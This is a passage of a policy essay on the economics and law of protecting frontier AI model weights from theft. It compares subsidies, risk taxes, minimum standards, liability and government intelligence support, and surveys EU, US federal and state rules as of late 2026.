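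An 80 percent subsidy on all security spending would cost the government $613 million a year. The developer would have spent $287 million without help, so $230 million of the subsidy pays for security the developer would have bought anyway. A subsidy only on spending above $287 million would have the same effect and cost $383 million, but the government doesn't know how much the developer would have spent without help. If the government uses last year's budget as the baseline, the developer has a reason to keep this year's budget low to lower next year's baseline.

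The taxes that pay for a subsidy also discourage work and investment. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, the best subsidy rate in the example falls from 80 to about 73 percent.

A high subsidy rate also invites waste. A developer that pays 20 cents on the dollar loses only $2 million if a supplier overcharges by $10 million. If it relabels $200 million of ordinary data center costs as security, it collects $160 million and the model is no safer. An auditor can check that an invoice is real but will struggle to tell whether a new building is for security or capacity. The government could instead pay a fixed sum to any developer whose defenses survive a demanding test attack. This would give developers a reason to find the cheapest protection that works.

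A subsidy also makes a risky model cheaper to keep. It cuts the developer's yearly cost of security and theft from $675 million to $326 million, while a risk tax that led to the same security would raise it to $1,632 million. Each model would be equally safe under either policy, but developers would keep more of them under the subsidy.

### When a required minimum beats a price

A tax or subsidy changes the price of security and lets the developer decide how much to buy, while a standard fixes the amount. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In his model, a regulator has to choose a policy before it knows a firm's costs, but the firm knows them when it acts. The advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is roughly

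σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of one more unit, and C″ is how steeply that cost rises. B″ is the slope of the benefit from one more unit, which is zero if that benefit is constant and negative if it falls. A price works better than a fixed quantity if the cost of one more unit changes more steeply than the benefit, and worse if it changes less steeply.

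With one developer and a fixed threat, the argument supports a price. Cutting the probability of theft by one percentage point is worth $250 million to society whatever the starting probability, so B″ is zero, while the cost of each further cut rises quickly. The table compares a required minimum of $766 million with an 80 percent subsidy when the government is wrong about one part of the example.

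| What turns out to be true | Society's yearly loss with the minimum | Society's yearly loss with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| A dollar is ten times less effective | $536 million | None |
| A dollar is ten times more effective | $325 million | None |
| Baseline probability is 3 percent | $405 million | None |
| Developer's own loss is $50 billion | $41 million | $607 million |
| External loss is $200 billion | $3,008 million | $3,008 million |

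In the first three rows, the subsidized developer adjusts its spending to what it knows about its own security, an assumption that earlier evidence gives some reason to doubt. The minimum does better in the fourth row because a developer with that much to lose would spend more than the minimum anyway, while the subsidy leads it to spend far too much. Neither policy corrects a mistake about the external loss.

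The comparison changes when a thief can choose among several developers with similar models. Suppose four developers respond to a subsidy by cutting a thief's chance of success to 3 percent, while a fifth, for which security is more expensive, stops at 15 percent. A thief who wants any near-frontier model will target the fifth. Extra security at one developer is very valuable until it matches the others, then adds almost nothing. Because the benefit of extra security drops so sharply at that point, Weitzman's argument favors fixing the quantity of security rather than subsidizing it.

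A minimum standard can also be easier to enforce than a tax. To tax the remaining risk, the government would have to estimate the probability of theft at each developer, which is much harder than checking whether the weights are on an isolated network.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared rules set in advance with lawsuits after the harm. Liability works better when firms know more about the risk than the regulator does, and it uses little public money until someone is hurt. Regulation works better when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it causes or when victims might never sue. Secret theft by a state leads to no lawsuit, so regulation works better in that case. Knowledge of the risk is divided between the developer, which understands its own systems, and intelligence agencies, which understand the attackers.

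Shavell also argued for using both liability and regulation, with a lower minimum than regulation alone would need. In the example, a developer that expects to pay half of outsiders' losses spends $571 million voluntarily, so a $500 million minimum wouldn't affect it. But the minimum would raise spending at a developer worth $6 billion, which would otherwise spend only $324 million because it couldn't pay the full damages.

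### A common standard among rivals

If two developers would each build a $1.2 billion facility only when confident that the other will, a law requiring both to build gives them that confidence. Once both facilities exist, neither developer wants to give up its own. The law also protects a careful developer from losing customers to a faster rival, as long as the rival is covered too.

If the facility costs $2 billion, each developer saves $500 million a year by not building when its rival does, so the regulator has to keep enforcing the rule. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion a year to outweigh the saving. In an illustrative scheme by Mitch and colleagues, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, so a violation would have to last more than six months to cost $1 billion. They also suggest capping fines at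 about 2 percent of yearly revenue, which would rule out a $1 billion fine for any developer with revenue below $50 billion. Their regulator could also suspend training or deployment, which would probably worry a developer more than a fine.

A badly written standard can be expensive and still protect nothing. For example, it might require most of the features of an isolated facility but leave a gap that a capable state can exploit.

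A uniform rule can also shut out small companies. Suppose the theft of a start-up's model would cost the start-up $200 million and outsiders $300 million. The socially optimal spending on security is then about $22 million, and a rule that required $766 million would probably put the company out of business.

Regulators can avoid this by setting stricter rules for more dangerous models. Mitch and colleagues propose sorting models by the computing power used to train them, with the strictest tier above 10²⁶ operations. Computing power is easier to check than danger, but it is only a rough measure of it. As training methods improve, a developer could use less computing power to build a model as capable as one at that threshold, and the new model would fall into a lower tier.

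### What only a government can supply

A government has information and legal powers that developers can't buy. Threat intelligence is the clearest case, because private security firms sell warnings but can't lawfully break into a foreign agency's network to find out what it is planning. Suppose an intelligence operation costs $400 million a year, and its warnings cut the probability of theft at each of five developers by one percentage point. That cut is worth $50 million a year to each developer. Together they would pay at most $250 million a year, so they wouldn't fund the operation, although its warnings are worth $1.25 billion a year when outsiders' losses are included.

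Warnings help only if they reach people who can act on them. An agency may withhold details that would expose its sources, and a developer's engineers may lack the clearance to read them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a House draft from June 2026 would have renewed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lets companies and agencies exchange threat intelligence.

A developer vetting staff can check a candidate's references and criminal record, but only the government can compare the candidate's name with classified files on foreign agents. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to government vetting programs. But many AI researchers are foreign citizens, and a process designed for military secrets might exclude people a developer badly needs.

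Government teams can also imitate a state attacker better than most commercial testers can. The National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already offer free test attacks to defense contractors, and Mitch and colleagues propose extending them to AI developers. But an intelligence agency has a reason to keep quiet about some of the flaws it knows, because it may want to use them itself.

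The case for publicly owned facilities is weaker. A government can add armed guards and counterintelligence, but companies already know how to build data centers. A shared site might save money. If it cost $3 billion a year and housed five developers' models, each developer would pay $600 million, half of the $1.2 billion for the facility in the example. However, a thief who got in could steal all five models at once, and the government would gain considerable power over the companies inside.

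### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to organize AI security and rate their trade-offs.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
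| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Government-enforced standards would need a new law and would cover every developer whose models are risky enough. An institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers, arrange test attacks and punish violations. Developers would have to report serious security incidents within 72 hours.

Authorization for federal use would extend the program that approves cloud services for government agencies. The White House could start it without Congress. A developer that failed to meet the requirements would lose its federal customers, but it could decide it didn't need them.

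Under industry certification, a consortium would set standards, have outside auditors check its members and publish the names of those that failed. Membership would be voluntary, so strict rules might drive companies away. Under the fourth approach, the government would help write standards, share intelligence and offer its testing and vetting services, without any binding rules.

The ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews, and the interviews included relatively few current employees of AI companies. The plan rated highest for security has baseline controls that would roughly match SL3 and more demanding requirements that would aim for SL3 and SL4. A developer could comply fully with this plan and still be exposed to the most capable states' top operations, which only SL5 is meant to stop.

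Certification suits developers that are waiting for one another to act, because they all gain by committing together. But they have much less reason to vote for protection that mainly benefits outsiders. Mitch and colleagues say that strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that a milder view of the danger supports lighter arrangements.

### The law in December 2026

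The European Union imposes the most direct legal duty to protect model weights. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Under the code, they should state which attackers their defenses are meant to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, and should have their models evaluated externally, with some exceptions. A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if a more capable one is free to download, which makes sense because stealing the weaker model would add little harm.

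Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $9 billion in revenue, the maximum is $270 million, slightly more than the net $265 million a year that the developer in the example saves by spending too little.

American state laws on frontier AI mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum level of security and requires no outside audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. Lori Trahan's office (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws and wants to turn all three into federal standards for transparency,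 auditing and whistleblower protection. The auditing presumably comes from the Illinois law, since the other two don't require outside audits.

The Pentagon's established cybersecurity rules for contractors protect the government's information, which usually doesn't include a developer's own model weights. In the defense authorization act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI systems it buys, covering theft and tampering, and to put them into its contracts. Such requirements bind only developers that sign contracts containing them.

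The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and doesn't mention securing model weights. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it commits each company to controls on how its models behave, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. It doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. But the companies agreed to meet and set standards, so they could add weight security later.

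The proposed FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, goes further. According to a summary from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that covers the cybersecurity of model weights, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks. How much the law improved security would depend largely on those requirements. If developers only had to describe their defenses, the effect would be much like that of California's law.

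The bill would also require two kinds of outside check. Transformer reports that large developers would need a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the law, and that the very largest would also have to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. Under the bill's text, that organization would judge whether the developer's framework and its handling of risk were adequate, so a developer that met all its commitments could still fail if those commitments were too weak.

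The federal bill would count unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. California counts such access only if it leads to death or injury. The federal rule would so produce better data on thefts, if developers discover them. The June draft that preceded the bill would also have had the Government Accountability Office audit the security of model weights, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

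None of this is law yet. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By the end of that month, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when bills that haven't passed expire and must be reintroduced. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

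The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That objection is weaker here because the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Letting states go further also gives some protection if the federal minimum is too low, which is the more expensive mistake when the external loss is uncertain.
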